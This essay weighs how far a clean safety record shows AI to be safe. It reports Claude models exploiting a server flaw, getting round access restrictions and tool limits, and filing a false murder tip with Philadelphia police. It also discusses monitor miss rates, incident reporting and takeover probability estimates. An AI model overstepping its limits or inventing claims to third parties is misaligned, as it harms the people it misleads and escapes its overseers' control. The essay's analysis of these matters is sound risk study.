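Smaller failures can be harder to find. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four further kinds of behavior. Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

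Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it landed on one about an unsolved murder, which included a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. It wrote in the form that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description.

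ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on July 18, and that Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it and the police could not have reported the problem themselves. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behavior.

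A delay like this weakens the most recent part of any clean record. If failures take 72 days to come to light, a year without known failures is evidence about only the first 293 days. The fourth break-in took about seven months to find, and with that delay a clean year would be evidence about only the first five months. Insurers have long allowed for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't yet reported. People who cite a clean year of AI development should do the same, especially since the newest models have the shortest records.

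Detection can also get worse as danger grows. If the true number of failures doubled each year, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, while the share that people noticed fell from 80% to 40%, 20% and 10%, the public would hear of eight failures every year. Reports can also exaggerate the growth in danger. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit cases, lists more than 1,600, and the monthly count is rising, but some of that rise may come from wider use of AI or from people paying more attention.

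### What developers must report

Two state laws will add to the public record. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report one, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), a White House mandate also requires AI companies to report security incidents.

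The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. In the Philadelphia case, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice to the police. Anthropic did not know what had happened for the first 72 days, so a 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the last nine. The tip probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, since California's definition centers on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic danger. The official tally could therefore stay at zero while smaller failures, which would reveal a trend early, became more common.

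Requiring companies to report failures can also make the careful ones look worse. If two companies each have 20 failures, and one finds ten while the other finds one, the public will see the more diligent company as ten times as dangerous. To compare them fairly, people need to know how hard each one looked.

One way to estimate how many failures the monitors miss is to plant fake ones in the logs and count how many they catch. Catching 20 out of 20 would rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate above 14%. Another way is to let outsiders search for missed failures. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to staff and transcripts for at least eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents.

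### Warnings that did not come true

Skeptics of AI risk often rely on a much longer clean record, the history of failed predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as catastrophes that people expected to end civilization, and places the fear of AI last in the series.

The blog Cold Button Issues used the anthropic shadow to answer Ryan Briggs's earlier version of this argument. It argued that because nobody can observe a correct prediction of the end of the world, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job." Toby Crisford objected in the comments that survival adds no evidence once the record is known. He is right, and the record is evidence against the preachers. If they had been correct even half the time, humanity would have had about one chance in a quadrillion of surviving 50 of their predicted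 dates.

But that is evidence about the average prediction of doom, and it applies to AI only if warnings about AI resemble the others. Briggs thinks they do, because they closely follow the pattern of religious prophecies about a messiah. He also relayed a different reading, in which the danger may be real but people describe it through a story they already know. And not all the predictions on Palladium's list have failed. The belief that a nuclear war would kill everyone is a claim about what such a war would do, and no war between nuclear powers has yet tested it.

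Scott Alexander has a reply that doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, he imagines a doctor who warns a patient before every dose of an untested drug. The patient takes 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500, and is fine each time. The patient decides that the warnings are worthless, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argues that when people say an eventual danger might arrive now, and it doesn't, they haven't made a failed prediction.

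His readers objected that any drug is deadly at some dose, but people disagree about whether AI becomes deadly at some level of ability. One asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless.

Another reader answered with the example of a person who is 99% sure that something will happen in the next 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. The table shows what that person should believe as the days go by.

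| Days without the event | Chance that it will still happen | Chance that it will happen the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |

This example gives some support to both sides. The quiet days count against the prediction, and after 990 of them the person should think it as likely to be right as wrong. But the danger on the next day is fifty times what it was on the first. Similarly, as a bus gets later, it becomes more likely that the company has canceled it, but also more likely that it will arrive in the next minute.

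The example works because the prediction has a deadline. Actuarial tables play a similar role for predictions about a person's death, but no such table exists for AI. One reply gave the example that if Fidel Castro had lived to 110, this should barely have affected anyone's belief that he was mortal, whereas living to 150 would have called for another explanation.

Failed warnings should also count in proportion to how strongly people made them. A forecaster who gave catastrophe a 50% chance in each of the last four years has lost credibility by a factor of 16 relative to someone who saw no danger. One who gave it 5% a year has lost about a fifth. When readers of Astral Codex Ten asked which specific predictions of AI danger had failed, one who had assumed there were many admitted to not knowing where to find them.

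### More than 10% within a decade

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that people there truly believe AI could kill everyone. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI.

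This is well above the median of 3% by 2100 among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A clean record provides almost no evidence about which estimate is right. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and at that rate the chance of four clean years is 96%. Four clean years therefore favor zero risk over Hubinger's figure by only 1.04 to one. It would take about 66 clean years to reach two to one, and longer if the risk is concentrated in the later years.

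Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such numbers "a hunch with a percent sign." Nobody has a frequency of AI-caused extinctions to work from, whereas rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights. In her view, averaging many experts' guesses doesn't help if none has a basis. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that these forecasters have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which would more than double the yearly risk he had in mind.

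She is right that Hubinger's figure is a judgment and not a measurement, but so is any low figure. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes people who conclude "it'll be fine" from "we can't predict anything about it." With no data, a critic has no more basis for 0.1% than Hubinger has for 10%. A government deciding whether to regulate AI still has to act as if some range of values were plausible.

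Other critics ask for a better argument rather than better data. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at the companies sincerely hold these beliefs, but says he has never seen any of them explain convincingly how a superintelligence would get from wanting to destroy humanity to killing every person. His objection is mainly about Q. He thinks those who predict extinction underestimate how hard humans would be to wipe out, even if AI systems did turn on them.

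Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related point with a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the dangerous event, the exposure is what people stand to lose, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. If the fear is that AI will help someone design an extremely deadly virus, virologists should judge whether such a virus is possible, and epidemiologists should judge whether it would reach everyone. AI might only bring forward an invention that would have come anyway. Benthall finds it odd that the alarm is about AI when it could equally be about weak public health systems or nuclear arsenals.

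His list of experts is incomplete, because a virologist can't say whether an AI system would try to build the virus. An estimate needs both kinds of knowledge. For illustration, give AI systems a 50% chance of trying to take control within a decade, a 40% chance of succeeding if they try, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if they succeed:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

Halving all three numbers gives about 1%, and doubling them gives 80%. Two people who differ by a factor of four on each number therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 64.

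Breaking the estimate into steps at least shows what evidence would change it. Reruns and realistic tests are evidence about the first step, since they show how models behave when they have a chance to do harm. Attacks on well-defended computer networks are evidence about part of the second. Epidemiologists can study part of the third in ordinary outbreaks, because people survive those to count the cases.
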